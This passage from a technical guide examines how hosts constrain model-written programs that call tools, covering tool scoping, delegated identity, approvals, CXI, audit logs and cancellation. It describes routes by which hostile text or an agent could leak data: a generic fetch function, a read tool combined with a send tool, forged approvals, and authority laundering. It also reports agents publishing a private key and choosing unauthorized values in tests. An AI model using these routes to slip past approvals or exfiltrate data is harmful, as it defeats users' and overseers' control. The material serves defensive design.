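A binding restricts a program only as much as its least restrictive function does. For example, Varda and Pai connect an agent to a server that provides documentation for one of Cloudflare's software projects, and the generated interface has four functions. Three fetch or search that project's documentation and code, but the other, `fetch_generic_url_content`, fetches any web address.

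The sandbox in this example has no internet access, but a program can have the function fetch an address on any server, and that address can contain data the program has read. The function's description says to use it for links found in the documentation, but the function accepts any text as input. It follows `robots.txt`, a file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to avoid certain pages, but anyone collecting stolen data on their own server would leave that file empty.

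Carey's server covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools. Their descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, while describing each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million. This saving doesn't change what the agent can do, because a program run through `execute` can call `cloudflare.request()` with any method and any path.

The access token limits what that function can do. When users connect an agent, they choose which permissions its token will have, and Cloudflare's servers enforce the choice. This is a real grant, but it applies to the whole connection, not to one program. In Carey's example, the agent first lists a website's firewall rules and can then adjust them. If the user has approved both actions, a program that only needs to list the rules can also change them.

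Such a tool can also gain capabilities after someone has reviewed it. Carey presents it as a benefit that agents will be able to use new Cloudflare products without new tool definitions. For the user, this means an unchanged tool may be able to do more whenever Cloudflare adds operations that the token's permissions cover.

### From an HTTP tool to a summary tool

Each tool below could send Harlow its total, and each is a single entry in the catalog.

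| Tool | What the program chooses | What the program can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| `http_request` | Method, address, headers and body | Any request to any server the host can reach, including private ones inside the firm |
| `send_email` | Address and text | Any message to anyone |
| `email_harlow` | Text | One message to Harlow, with any content |
| `send_summary` | Two numbers | One message to Harlow, in fixed wording |

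`http_request` can be worse than giving the sandbox its own network access, because the request comes from the host, and servers inside the firm may trust the host's address. `send_summary` takes about a dozen lines:

```
let sent = false;   // the host creates a new one for each run

async function send_summary({ count, total }) {
  if (!Number.isSafeInteger(count) || count < 0) throw new Error("count must be a whole number");
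  if (!Number.isFinite(total) || total < 0) throw new Error("total must be an amount");
  if (sent) throw new Error("This run has already sent its summary");
  sent = true;
  await mail.send({
    to: harlow.accountsEmail,
    text: `Unpaid invoices: ${count}. Total due: ${total.toFixed(2)}.`
  });
}
```

The function sets `sent` before it contacts the mail service. If it set `sent` afterwards, two simultaneous calls could both pass the check. The program therefore can't try again if the mail service fails, but failing to send a bill is better than sending it twice.

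The guest program is now shorter than the original:

```
const invoices = await tools.harlow_unpaid();
const total = invoices.reduce((sum, inv) => sum + inv.amount, 0);
await tools.send_summary({ count: invoices.length, total });
```

It doesn't specify a client or an address, so the model can't get either wrong. The model could still send a false total. It could also disguise other information as numbers, but two JavaScript numbers hold at most 16 bytes, enough for a short password and far too little for a ledger.

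The host could remove even that risk by adding up the invoices itself, but then the firm wouldn't need a guest program. Each step down the table moves some work from the model to a developer, who has to foresee the task. A firm that bills clients every week can justify writing `send_summary`. For a question that somebody asks once, the host may have to accept a wider tool and require approval to use it.

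### Tools that make tools

A tool that runs programs is as hard to review as one that accepts any database query. OpenClaw gives the model two control tools: `exec`, which runs a guest program, and `wait`, which resumes a paused one. Ordinary tools go into the catalog that guest programs use, but control tools should stay out of it. A guest program that could call `exec` could start more programs, and each one might get its own time limit.

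Keeping `exec` out of the catalog achieves little if another tool in it can run code. OpenClaw's guest programs can use a shell tool where the user has enabled one, and OpenAI lets developers offer programs a shell or a code interpreter. A program with access to such a tool can also do everything the tool permits.

The same applies to tools that start agents. OpenClaw's `sessions_create`, for example, opens an independent session that continues after the program ends. If the new session has a larger catalog than the program, a host that registers `sessions_create` also grants the program some use of that larger catalog.

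A system that saves model-generated code also needs a rule for what to save. Cloudflare's Code Mode can store a useful program as a *snippet*, which later programs can find and run. According to Cloudflare, the application, not the model, reviews a finished run and decides whether to save it. Code Mode will save a run in any state, so the application also has to check that the run succeeded.

A saved snippet does not retain access to its original tools. It runs only if the connectors from its original run are available again, and the host records its calls as part of the new run. However, its text still carries over between runs, so if a hostile email influenced the original program, saving that program would preserve the influence. This is a good reason for the application, not the model, to decide whether to save it.

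Zhang's Agent libOS gives agents much more freedom to change themselves. Agents can write new tools, load packaged instructions called Skills, start child processes and save their state for reuse. Zhang's rule is that an agent may change what it can ask for, but doing so does not change what it is authorized to affect.

An agent's self-written tools run under Deno and can reach the rest of the system through one function, `libos.syscall`. Requests made through it undergo the same checks as requests from built-in tools. Agent libOS rejects every `import` in this code, including those Deno would otherwise allow unchecked. Loading a Skill that mentions the shell doesn't grant permission to use the shell, and a child process gets only the capabilities its parent passes on.

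An operation goes ahead only if all of the following hold:

- The process is still running.
- It has a capability for the resource.
- The operation is within the limits set for the task.
- A rule or a person has approved it.
- It fits within the resource budget.
- It goes through one of the runtime's own typed operations.

No item can replace another, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. The rule's main exception is that an agent receives a reference to any new object it creates. This is the same as parenthood in Miller's model, and it gives the agent no power over anything that already existed.

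### A read tool and a send tool

Suppose the host registers `list_invoices`, which accepts any client, and `email_harlow`. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, since the first only reads data and the second sends email only to Harlow. But a program that can call both can email Harlow what every other client owes.

The program gained no new authority by passing data from a tool that reads to a tool that sends, since it held references to both from the start. The host missed the leak because it reviewed the tools one at a time. Reviewing them in pairs is slow, because a catalog with 30 tools that read and 10 that send has 300 such pairs.

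This can happen without an attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes. The researchers saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this. They argue that a fixed policy could prevent it only with a blanket restriction, such as blocking the network, and that users would soon turn such a restriction off.

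The first remedy is to register narrow tools. If the host registers `harlow_unpaid` instead of `list_invoices`, the program has no other client's data to leak. If a task needs both broad read access and a way to send data, the host has to track the data itself.

Zhang's system labels data with its sensitivity, its owner and how far to trust it. When a process combines data, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among the inputs. The host keeps a register of destinations and the data each may receive. The model can't declare a destination trustworthy, and an unregistered destination can receive only data of normal sensitivity. For the bookkeeper, the host could clear Harlow's address to receive only Harlow's records.

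For some destinations, a person can approve an exception. Each approval covers one exact message to one destination and expires when the message is sent.

This caution makes labels accumulate, because the system keeps a label even when the output appears not to depend on the labelled input. If a process reads another client's file by mistake and then correctly adds up Harlow's invoices, the total carries both clients' labels, and the system may refuse to send it. People could end up approving many harmless messages.

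Agent libOS passed all 33 tasks in Zhang's main test suite. Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no false refusals, each out of 119. Those tasks follow fixed scripts, and Zhang designed both them and the system. With a real model, all 12 runs of the main workflows were safe, though Zhang cautions that these results describe one configuration and are not general rates. The results are reasonable evidence that the checks work as intended on the cases Zhang had in mind. Agent libOS can't stop an approved recipient from passing the data on.

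### Tools that do more than their descriptions

Even when a host combines its tools carefully, one of them may behave unexpectedly, especially if somebody else wrote it. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file but also sends the text's length to a service that collects usage statistics. This might be acceptable for an open-source project, but a company with secret code might object.

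Their proposal starts with an automatic analysis of the tool's code, which considers every way the code could run and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting servers. When the client connects to the tool's server, it receives this list, which the researchers call a *synopsis*. It then refuses any call whose possible effects would break the client's policy.

This is too strict by itself. The file tool takes its path as an argument, so the analysis must treat the tool as able to write anywhere. A policy that allows writes only in the project folder would then rule out every call to the tool, even those that stay within the folder.

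In this design, tool developers therefore wrap each risky operation in its own small sandbox. The client sends a policy with each call, and the sandbox checks the actual path against that policy just before the write. The analysis also checks whether a developer has forgotten a sandbox or failed to pass the policy to it. The client also needs proof that the server is running the code that the analysis examined, which requires remote attestation.

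Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on one real third-party MCP server, in experiments they call preliminary. The prototype correctly verified where the code used sandboxes and found effects that had no protection. The method is designed for careless developers and depends on them to add the sandboxes, which few will do until clients demand it. It also needs a policy to enforce. In the case of the published key, somebody would still have to specify that the copied file must not leave the machine.

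## Identity and policy in nested calls

A nested call should pass every check that the same call would face if the model made it directly. The catalog determines which tools a program can name, but many rules also depend on who is making the call, what the arguments are and whether someone has approved the call. The host can apply those rules only when the call arrives. If nested calls skipped these checks, a model could get around those rules by writing a program.

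OpenClaw follows this principle by sending nested calls through the same execution path as ordinary tool calls. A separate path for programs would need its own copy of each rule, and a developer who tightened one copy could forget the other.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the invoice program has found three unpaid invoices and calls `send_summary({ count: 3, total: 1450 })`. The host could handle the call like this:

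```
function openBridge(run) {              // run is the host's own record of this run
  return (name, args) => handleCall(run, name, args);
}

async function handleCall(run, name, args) {
  const tool = run.catalog.get(name);
  if (!tool) throw new Error("This run has no such tool");
  const input = Object.freeze(tool.parse(args));
  await hooks.beforeCall(run, name, input);
  const decision = policy.decide(run, name, input);
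  if (decision === "ask") await approvals.wait(run, name, input);   // throws if refused
  else if (decision !== "allow") throw new Error("Policy refused this call");
  const token = await credentials.get(run.user, tool.service);
  return tool.execute(input, token);
}
```

| Step | What the host does with this call | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Receives a tool name and plain data | The program may get hold of live host objects |
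| Run identity | Attaches its record of the run, which the bookkeeper started | The host can't tell whose rules apply |
| Catalog lookup | Finds `send_summary` among this run's tools | The program may reach any function in the host |
| Validation | Checks that both arguments are sensible numbers | Policy may judge a value one way and the tool may read it another way |
| Hooks | Runs checks the firm has added, such as a ban on outgoing mail during an audit | The firm's own rules cover only direct calls |
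| Policy | Decides whether this user's agent may bill Harlow | Everyone whose program has the tool gets the same rights |
| Approval | Waits for a person's decision if policy requires one | The message goes out without consent |
| Credential | Gets a token for the mail service | The tool needs a permanent key of its own |
| Execution | Sends exactly the input that passed the checks | Someone approves one message and the host sends another |

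Validation and hooks come before approval, because the person approving the call should see the final arguments. If a hook can change the arguments, the host has to validate them again. The host gets the credential last, because an approval may take hours and no token should sit unused during the wait.

OpenClaw lists what a nested call keeps from its run: the agent and session IDs, the sender and channel, the sandbox and approval policies, plugin hooks, the cancellation signal, progress updates and audit events. The sender matters when an agent works in a group chat. If a junior employee asks for something only the owner may do, a nested call without the sender's name might run with the owner's rights. Losing the sandbox policy could be worse, because a shell command meant for a container might run on the host.

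When a model resumes a paused program, OpenClaw also checks the session and rejects requests from a different one, so knowing a run's ID isn't enough to take the run over. A program can catch a refusal and continue, but it gains no new permissions, and every retry goes through the same checks.

### Identity comes from the host

In the code above, `openBridge` fixes the run before the guest program starts, and the program supplies only a tool name and arguments, so it cannot specify whom it acts for. If `send_summary` accepted a `user` argument, the program could pass `"owner"`, and the host would be relying on text that a model wrote, perhaps after reading a hostile email. Accepting a run number or a field such as `approved: true` from the program would create the same problem.

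In a Cloudflare binding, the host can fix the user and the run in `props`, as the Worker Loader example fixed the client. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* takes a similar approach with a connector for saving notes. The host creates the connector with the agent's storage, and the program passes only the text of a note, so no argument lets the program select another agent's storage.

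If every Deno program on a machine shares port 8700, the host can't use the port to identify which run a request belongs to. Giving each program its own connection, such as its standard input and output, lets the host identify the run.

Some services do need the caller to send an identifier back. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, so a server that has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the client a *handle*, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing the data under both the handle and a user ID taken from a verified token. Someone who guesses another user's handle then finds nothing, as with a guessed file number in Unix.

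### The caller field

When a program runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers and calls a customer's tool, the request reaches the customer's application with a `caller` field. OpenAI marks a call from a program like this:

```
"caller": { "type": "program", "caller_id": "call_prog_123" }
```

The `caller_id` matches the ID of the program that made the call. The application returns the field unchanged with the result, and OpenAI uses it to resume the right program. Anthropic puts the ID of the code run in `tool_id` and gives direct calls the type `direct`.

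The company's service sets the field, so the guest program can't write its own value as it could with an argument. For a tool that programs must never call, the safest test with Anthropic is to refuse any call whose type isn't `direct`. Anthropic labels every program call `code_execution_20260120`, even if the developer requested a newer version of the code execution tool, so a rule that checks for the newer name would never match.

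`caller` doesn't identify the user, so the application has to keep its own record of which user started which program and look up the user's rights there.

### Acting for the bookkeeper

When the host calls the accounting system, it can present the bookkeeper's identity in two ways. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) calls them impersonation and delegation. It extends OAuth, the usual system for giving one application limited access to another.

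With *impersonation*, the host gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from the bookkeeper, within whatever limits the token sets. The accounting system's log then shows that she read the invoices. With *delegation*, the host keeps its own identity, and the token names both of them. A delegated token for the invoice program might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://accounting.example",
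  "exp": 1791363660,
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "sub": "bookkeeper@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-host" }
}
```

`iss` names the service that issued the token, `aud` names the system it is for, and `exp` gives the time it expires. `scope` limits what the token permits. `sub` identifies the person who holds the rights, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the party using them.

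Delegation is better for agents because the accounting system can accept a payment order from the bookkeeper but refuse the same order from her agent, and an investigator can later see which of them acted. Impersonation is easier to add to an old system that supports only user accounts, but the host alone must then block requests that the bookkeeper may make and her agent may not.

If one service passes a request to another, `act` can contain an earlier `act`, and so on back to the first actor. Jones and colleagues allow the receiving system to base its decision only on the outer claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a firm can't use them to block requests that passed through a service it distrusts.

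In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by an individual author, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications supply useful pieces such as `act` but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. So two vendors may both support delegation and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

### Why a server must not pass on its token

A connector often reaches a service through an MCP server, which adds another call to the chain. Suppose the host sends a request to an accounting MCP server, which then calls the accounting system. The host's token is for the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other recipient and forbids it from forwarding the host's token. The server must use a separate token to call the accounting system.

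Forwarding the token would be simpler, but it can create a confused deputy even though the bookkeeper's rights are the same throughout. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the accounting system may treat a forwarded token as if it came from the MCP server or had been validated earlier in the chain. A client whose token works at the accounting system could also call it directly and avoid the MCP server's limits on requests. The logs become unreliable too, because requests can appear to come from a different source than the server that forwarded them.

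The separate token can still identify the bookkeeper. Jones and colleagues describe a service that exchanges the token it received for a new one meant for the system behind it, possibly with narrower permissions. In their example, the new token lasts one minute. With this exchange, the accounting system receives a token issued for it, with the bookkeeper as the subject and, if the firm uses delegation, the MCP server as the actor.

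### Approving a program does not approve its calls

An *approval* is a decision by a person or a policy that lets one pending call proceed. Because the model submits a whole program at once, a host could show the bookkeeper the source, ask her to approve it, and then allow every nested call.

A bookkeeper who approves a program before it runs is approving calls that don't exist yet. The source contains `send_summary({ count: invoices.length, total })`, but not the value of `total`. A loop may send one message or two hundred, depending on what the accounting system returns. Few bookkeepers read JavaScript, and even an expert can't tell from the source what data the program will receive. The bookkeeper may also be allowed to run programs but not to approve a payment that one of them requests.

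Approving the source is still a useful additional check, for instance by a developer about to reuse the program. The bookkeeper can also agree in advance to a limit such as "one message to Harlow, stating what it owes". The host can enforce that limit on each call, so her decision in effect creates a small grant and doesn't depend on the source.

Hosts can make this mistake by accident, because an approval system built for direct calls may check only the outer tool that runs code. The AI SDK, a widely used JavaScript library for building AI applications, has a code mode that doesn't currently integrate with the library's approval flows, according to its documentation. A developer who has marked `send_email` as needing approval can't assume the rule will apply when model-generated code calls the tool.

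Cloudflare avoids this problem in its simpler integration with the same library. According to Cloudflare's *AI SDK integration*, `createCodeTool()` leaves out tools that need approval, so programs can't call them. Developers who want programs to call them have to use the durable runtime, which can pause.

### A direct call or a pause

OpenAI's advice to use direct calls for writes and approval-sensitive actions keeps the program simple. If the model calls `send_summary` itself, the bookkeeper sees the actual figures before she agrees, and the program doesn't have to pause for her answer because it has already finished.

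The disadvantage is that the total passes through the model, which could copy it wrongly or respond to hostile text in the program's output. In a program that pauses, the value goes straight from the calculation to the call. This difference matters more when several steps need approval and each depends on the one before. OpenAI also supports pausing, since an MCP tool's approval rule can stop a program until someone decides.

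A pause for approval has to last as long as people take to answer. On Anthropic's platform, a program stops waiting for a tool result after about four minutes and receives a timeout error. Claude typically then retries the call. If the bookkeeper approves the first request after that, the application might send the summary twice. The application should cancel the first request when the program stops waiting.

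OpenClaw keeps the paused program, either as a live worker or as a saved copy of the QuickJS engine's state. The program can continue exactly where it stopped, but restarting the host destroys it. Cloudflare keeps a record of the calls and runs the program again, so the program can wait much longer for approval.

A direct call is usually better for one message at the end of a task. It needs no special machinery, and the bookkeeper can compare the figure with the program's output.

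### How Cloudflare replays a program

Cloudflare gives each run a fixed ID and each connector call within it a sequence number. Suppose `send_summary` needs approval. The two passes through the invoice program look like this:

| Number | Call | First pass | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `harlow_unpaid()` | The host runs the call and records the rows | The program gets the recorded rows |
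| 2 | `send_summary({ count: 3, total: 1450 })` | The host records the call as pending and aborts the pass | The host sends the message |

The abort discards the sandbox and everything in it. If the bookkeeper approves, the host starts a new sandbox with the same source. The program repeats its calculation from the recorded rows and reaches the second call with the same arguments, which now goes through. It then runs until it finishes or reaches another call that needs approval. If the bookkeeper refuses, the run ends, but refusing doesn't undo earlier calls.

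The recorded rows keep the message the same as the one she approved, but they can be out of date. If Harlow pays an invoice while the request is waiting, the host still sends the old total. A developer can mark a read so that the host repeats it on every pass, but the new total would then not match the pending call, and the run would end with an error.

Ending the run is correct because the bookkeeper approved one method with one set of arguments, and the number 2 only marks the call's place in the program. If the host accepted whatever call came second on the next pass, her approval of 1,450 could authorize a message about 14,500. Cloudflare therefore requires the connector, method and arguments for each number to match on every pass. It also fails a run if a recorded value exceeds 1,000,000 characters, because shortening the value would give the next pass different data.

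A legitimate program can fail this test because its arguments change between passes, for example if it adds today's date to the message and the bookkeeper answers tomorrow. Cloudflare provides `codemode.step()`, which runs a piece of code once, records its value and returns that value on later passes. The model has to include this call in its code wherever it uses dates, random numbers or similar values.

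Parallel calls can cause a less obvious failure, because Cloudflare numbers calls in the order they reach the host. If a program uses `Promise.all()` to start several calls together, the request for invoices may reach the host before the request for the exchange rate on one pass and after it on the next. The numbers then no longer match, even though the program hasn't changed. Cloudflare advises making calls one at a time in any run that might pause. This loses some of the speed that makes programs attractive, so a host might let the program collect data in parallel first and leave the approved action for a later run.

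Replay also affects how developers write tools. The `send_summary` tool in the previous section uses an ordinary variable to track whether it has already sent a message. Cloudflare may create a new connector for the second pass, which would reset the variable to `false`, so the developer has to store that fact permanently under the run's ID.

In Cloudflare's sample code, an approval identifies only the run, while a rejection identifies the run and the sequence number. An application that copies this code should check that the pending call is still the one on the screen. Otherwise, a double click could approve the program's next request before anyone has read it. The application also has to check who is approving, because the sample code doesn't.

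### Forged approvals

An approval validly adds to the grant only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. If the guest program, the model or anyone else could forge an approval that the host accepts, the program would gain authority it was never properly granted, even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

Forgery is a practical risk because many chat applications keep no record of the conversation on the server. The user's browser sends the whole conversation, including earlier approvals, with every request, and whoever controls the browser can edit it.

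Type declarations for the AI SDK's experimental code mode include a function that validates an approval response from the "model/client history" when the program resumes. They also reserve a label for approval requests, which host tools must not use for other kinds of interruption. The decision must be a boolean, which matters because JavaScript treats any non-empty string as true in a condition, including "false". The library shows the person the original inner tool and its input, so the request concerns the nested call, not the program around it.

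These declarations are hard to reconcile with the documentation's warning that approvals aren't integrated, so developers should treat the feature as unfinished. The declarations also don't show what the validation compares. If it checks only that a response has the right form, a well-formed forgery would pass.

TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing* describes the same limit. In its simplest mode, the server rebuilds pending approvals from the history the client sends. The server validates that history, but it "remains client-provided input", and this mode can't guarantee that an approved call runs exactly once.

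This may be acceptable when the person at the browser is also the approver, since the bookkeeper gains nothing by forging a decision she could make herself. It isn't acceptable if her manager has to approve, or if other software can alter the history. In either case, the host itself should store the pending request and accept a decision only from a logged-in person with the right to make it. It should apply that decision only once, and only to the exact tool and arguments in the request. Cloudflare stores pending calls on the server, and an old approval can't restart a run that has finished.

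### Too many approvals

If the bookkeeper bills forty clients, a host that asks her to approve every message will interrupt her forty times. By the thirtieth, she may be approving them without reading, and the approval then protects very little. Commey's test results also depended on attentive reviewers.

The best remedy is often a narrower tool. `send_summary` can send only fixed wording to a known client, so the firm may decide that it needs no approval below a certain amount. Policy can then decide the routine cases. The rules in AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* let a developer approve or refuse calls automatically and leave the rest to a person. By default, however, tools run without approval, so if a developer adds a dangerous tool and forgets to write its rule, calls to it will run unchecked. A host for guest programs should refuse or ask by default.

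The host can also combine the requests. The program returns the forty messages as a list, and the bookkeeper sees one table of clients and totals. If she approves it, the host sends exactly those messages. This is easier to review than forty windows, because an unusually large total stands out beside the others. She still has to look at the table, and the host has to reject any message that isn't in it.

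### Context-to-Execution Integrity

These rules about identity, arguments and approvals all fail if the host checks each one against a slightly different action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a system, CXI, that ties them to a single description of the action, called a *manifest*. CXI is meant to prevent what Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up choosing or triggering an action. For example, an agent might copy an invoice note saying "approved by the owner" into an approval field.

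CXI requires three kinds of authority for the same manifest:

- *Field authority* covers values that direct the action, such as the recipient. Each must come from a trusted source or from a *typed release*, a value that trusted code has checked and cleared for that one field.
- *Effect authority* covers content that the receiving system interprets, such as a database command or a change to source code. Trusted code approves the exact effect in a known starting state, so approval of a code change for one version of a project doesn't extend to another version.
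- *Invocation authority* covers whether the call may happen at all. It takes the form of a capability that the host records as spent before the action runs.

The host computes a short fingerprint of the manifest, and any later change to the action produces a different fingerprint and blocks the action. For Harlow's summary, the address would come from the client record, and the total would need a typed release if policy treats the invoice data as untrusted. If a loop repeated the same correct message, the second send would fail because the program has already used its one permission to send, whereas a check of the arguments alone would not catch the repeat.

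In Santos-Grueiro's tests of CXI, checking only a call's format let the unauthorized action through in all 192 prepared cases. CXI blocked every unauthorized action and still admitted the harmless calls. Against another 20 attacks, three partial versions of the system blocked 12, 10 and 8, while the full version blocked all 20. The partial versions imitate general approaches and aren't the rival systems themselves.

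The live tests included 400 coding tasks, of which the agents completed 231 safely. No executed action lacked the required authority. In 73 of the remaining tasks the host couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 it didn't authorize the effect, and in 35 the action ran but didn't complete the task. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through text that agents read, 204 actions passed the full check, and none was unauthorized.

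In one adversarial test, open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters) chose an unauthorized value in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the rules reduced this to 67. For models available only through a company's service, the number fell from 85 of 400 to none. Telling a model the policy is clearly worthwhile, but it didn't prevent every unauthorized choice by the open-weight models, so a host still needs these checks.

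The finding of no unauthorized actions means only that no action violated the policy, and the policy itself can be wrong. The policies in the evaluation covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields. An audit initially found 18 faults in them, nine of them serious, including approvals in ordinary language and content that nobody had marked as having effects. Santos-Grueiro corrected these, but another firm would probably make similar mistakes. CXI also protects only actions that pass through its gate.

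CXI has to track what influenced each value, which would be harder with guest programs because they can combine their inputs in any way. A cautious host would have to treat every argument a program sends as influenced by everything the program has read. That is manageable for `send_summary`, whose two numbers are easy to check, but much harder for a tool that accepts any database command.

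## Events and cancellation in nested calls

After the host allows a nested call, it still has to record what happened and may have to stop the program partway through. When someone cancels a program, the record is often the only way to find out what the program had already done.

### Why the program's output is not a record

When a model calls tools directly, every result goes back to the model, so the conversation serves as a rough log. Nested calls leave no such log on platforms such as Anthropic's, where the model sees only the program's final output. In Nous Research's agent Hermes, that output is whatever the script prints, according to the company's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)*.

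A script can print anything. Suppose the invoice program ends like this, using `text`, the output function in OpenAI's runtime:

```
try {
  await tools.send_summary({ count: invoices.length, total });
} catch (error) {
  // carry on
}
text("Summary sent to Harlow.");
```

If policy blocks the call, the program still prints that it sent the summary, and the model passes this on to the bookkeeper. Conversely, if the program sends the summary and then crashes on a later line, its output is an error, and the model may run it again.

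The source code doesn't show which branch the program took or how often a loop ran. OpenClaw warns that nobody can reconstruct a missing history of nested calls from the source or the program's result. The host therefore has to record the calls as they arrive.

### What to record

A record of one nested call might look like this while the call is in progress:

```
{
  "run": "204",
  "parent": "exec_7",
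  "call": "204-21",
  "user": "bookkeeper@firm.example",
  "tool": "send_summary",
  "arguments": { "count": 20, "total": 9120 },
  "decision": { "result": "allow", "rule": "known-client-summary" },
  "started": "2026-10-07T09:00:00.500Z",
  "ended": null,
  "outcome": "executing"
}
```

`parent` identifies the model's request that started the program. `call` is the invocation identifier, which is unique to each call, so two identical messages from a loop still have separate records. The arguments are those that passed validation, and the decision identifies the rule or person that allowed the call. The host supplies every value, including the time, except the tool name and arguments.

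The host should record refused calls too. A program that calls five tools it wasn't granted may be the first sign that hostile text has influenced the model.

The host needs to record each call twice, once before the tool runs and once after. If it recorded calls only afterwards, a crash would leave no record of the calls in progress, which are the ones that most need investigating.

Arguments can contain private data, so the log needs its own access rules. OpenClaw bars secrets from its telemetry and limits how much of a tool's inputs the telemetry may contain. The two numbers in a `send_summary` call are harmless and useful to log. For a tool that accepts a whole document, the host could log a fingerprint of the text and store the document elsewhere.

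### Three vendors' records

OpenAI, OpenClaw and Cloudflare all link a nested call to its program, but they save different facts about it.

OpenAI returns three kinds of item. A `program` item contains the source and a `call_id`. Each nested call is a separate `function_call` item with its own `call_id` and a `caller` field that links it to the program. A `program_output` item gives the final result and a status, either `completed` or `incomplete`. These items show which program requested each call, but the customer's application has to record why it allowed the call and what the tool changed. The status describes only the program, so the script above could presumably finish as `completed` after failing to send anything.

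OpenClaw keeps a nested call's original parent and invocation identifiers when it reloads a session's history. A model provider may reuse a tool call's identifier in a later response, which could attach one program's calls to another. OpenClaw prevents this by including the program's identity in each nested identifier. If it replays the same call within the same run and response, the identifiers stay the same, so the log doesn't show one call as two.

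OpenClaw saves this activity only for completed calls and keeps only a temporary record of when a call starts. If the whole application crashes while `send_summary` is running, the saved history may have no entry for that call.

Cloudflare's runtime logs a call as `executing` before it invokes the connector and as `applied` after it has recorded the result. After a crash, a missing entry means the connector never ran, an `applied` entry means it returned a result, and an `executing` entry means the effect may or may not have happened.

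Cloudflare's log is too short-lived to be a firm's permanent record. When a new run begins, the runtime deletes older finished runs beyond a limit (50 by default). At that limit, a firm that bills forty clients a week in separate runs would lose each record within about nine days, so it would need to copy its records elsewhere to keep them.

In OpenClaw, a plugin can also keep a nested call out of the saved history, perhaps to protect private data. OpenClaw captures evidence of a call's effects before it tries to save the entry, so a successful call still counts as completed even if a plugin hides it, saving fails or someone cancels the run. The summary has gone to Harlow in each of these cases, and OpenClaw won't treat the call as safe to repeat. However, the plugin hooks that run when an agent finishes don't receive hidden calls, so an audit log built from those hooks would omit them.

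### Following a call into other services

If the host calls an accounting MCP server, which then calls the accounting system, each of the three has its own log. An investigator needs a way to match the entries. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, provides one in a short header called `traceparent`. The host might send the first of these lines to the MCP server, which sends the second to the accounting system:

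```
traceparent: 00-7c1f0e5ab2944d3386d1c0a9e57f2b60-1a2b3c4d5e6f7081-01
traceparent: 00-7c1f0e5ab2944d3386d1c0a9e57f2b60-93d07be4c5a8f216-01
```

The header contains a format version, a trace ID, a parent ID and two characters for flags. The trace ID stays the same throughout the chain. Each service replaces the parent ID with an ID for its own operation, so the accounting system can record which operation in the MCP server sent the request.

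MCP carries the same values in a message field called `_meta`. Several libraries already did this, and Model Context Protocol documented the key names so that developers wouldn't choose incompatible ones and break the links. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard key names in the July 2026 release let monitoring software show a tool call as one tree, from the host through the server to whatever the server calls.

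A trace is a poor substitute for the host's own record. The final `01` means that the caller may have recorded this request, but other services don't have to. Some tracing systems keep only one trace in a hundred to save money, which is enough to find slow services but not to prove that an email went out. W3C also forbids personal information in these fields, so the bookkeeper's identity has to stay in the host's record, alongside the trace ID.

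W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs that collide with real ones and make the monitoring data unusable. The host should therefore generate the ID itself rather than accept one from the guest program, and should never treat the ID as proof of who is calling.

### Cancellation as a tree

Everything a program sets in motion descends from one request by a user:

```
bookkeeper's request
└── model's request to run code
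    └── invoice program (run 204)
        ├── harlow_invoice --> accounting MCP server --> accounting system
        └── send_summary   --> mail service
```

Cancelling one node should stop that node and everything below it. If the bookkeeper presses Stop, the host cancels the whole tree. If a single read takes too long, the host cancels only that read, and the program can catch the error and continue.

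gRPC, a widely used system for calls between services, follows the same principle. gRPC's *Cancellation* explains that a cancellation should ideally reach all the work that the original call started, and that a missed deadline or a failed connection also triggers one. Developers may have to pass the signal along themselves. Microsoft tells users of its gRPC library to hand the *cancellation token*, the object that carries the signal, to every further call. If one tool fails to do this, everything below it keeps running.

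When the host cancels a program, it should follow five rules:

1. **Admit no new calls.** The bridge refuses anything more the program sends.
2. **Drop queued calls.** The host also withdraws requests for approval, or a late click could send a message from a program that someone has already stopped.
3. **Signal calls in flight.** The host asks each running tool to stop.
4. **Refuse late results.** A late reply can complete the host's record, but it doesn't go to the program.
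5. **Record unknown outcomes as unknown.** The host doesn't guess "failed" because no reply came.

Most of this fits in place of the last line of `handleCall`, the function that handled each call in the previous section:

```
const call = await log.begin(run, name, input);      // saved as "executing"
if (run.signal.aborted) {
  await log.end(call, "not sent");
  throw new Error("Someone cancelled this run");
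}
let result;
try {
  result = await tool.execute(input, token, run.signal);
} catch (error) {
  await log.end(call, error.notApplied ? "failed" : "unknown");
  throw error;
}
await log.end(call, "applied", result);
run.signal.throwIfAborted();                         // a late result stops here
return result;
```

The host checks `aborted` immediately before running the tool because the cancellation may have arrived during an earlier wait, such as an approval that took hours. A tool sets `notApplied` on an error only if the call definitely had no effect. If the log can't save the first entry, the tool never runs. If it can't save the last one, the log still shows the call as `executing`, and whoever reads it later has to treat the outcome as unknown.

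### Twenty reads and one send

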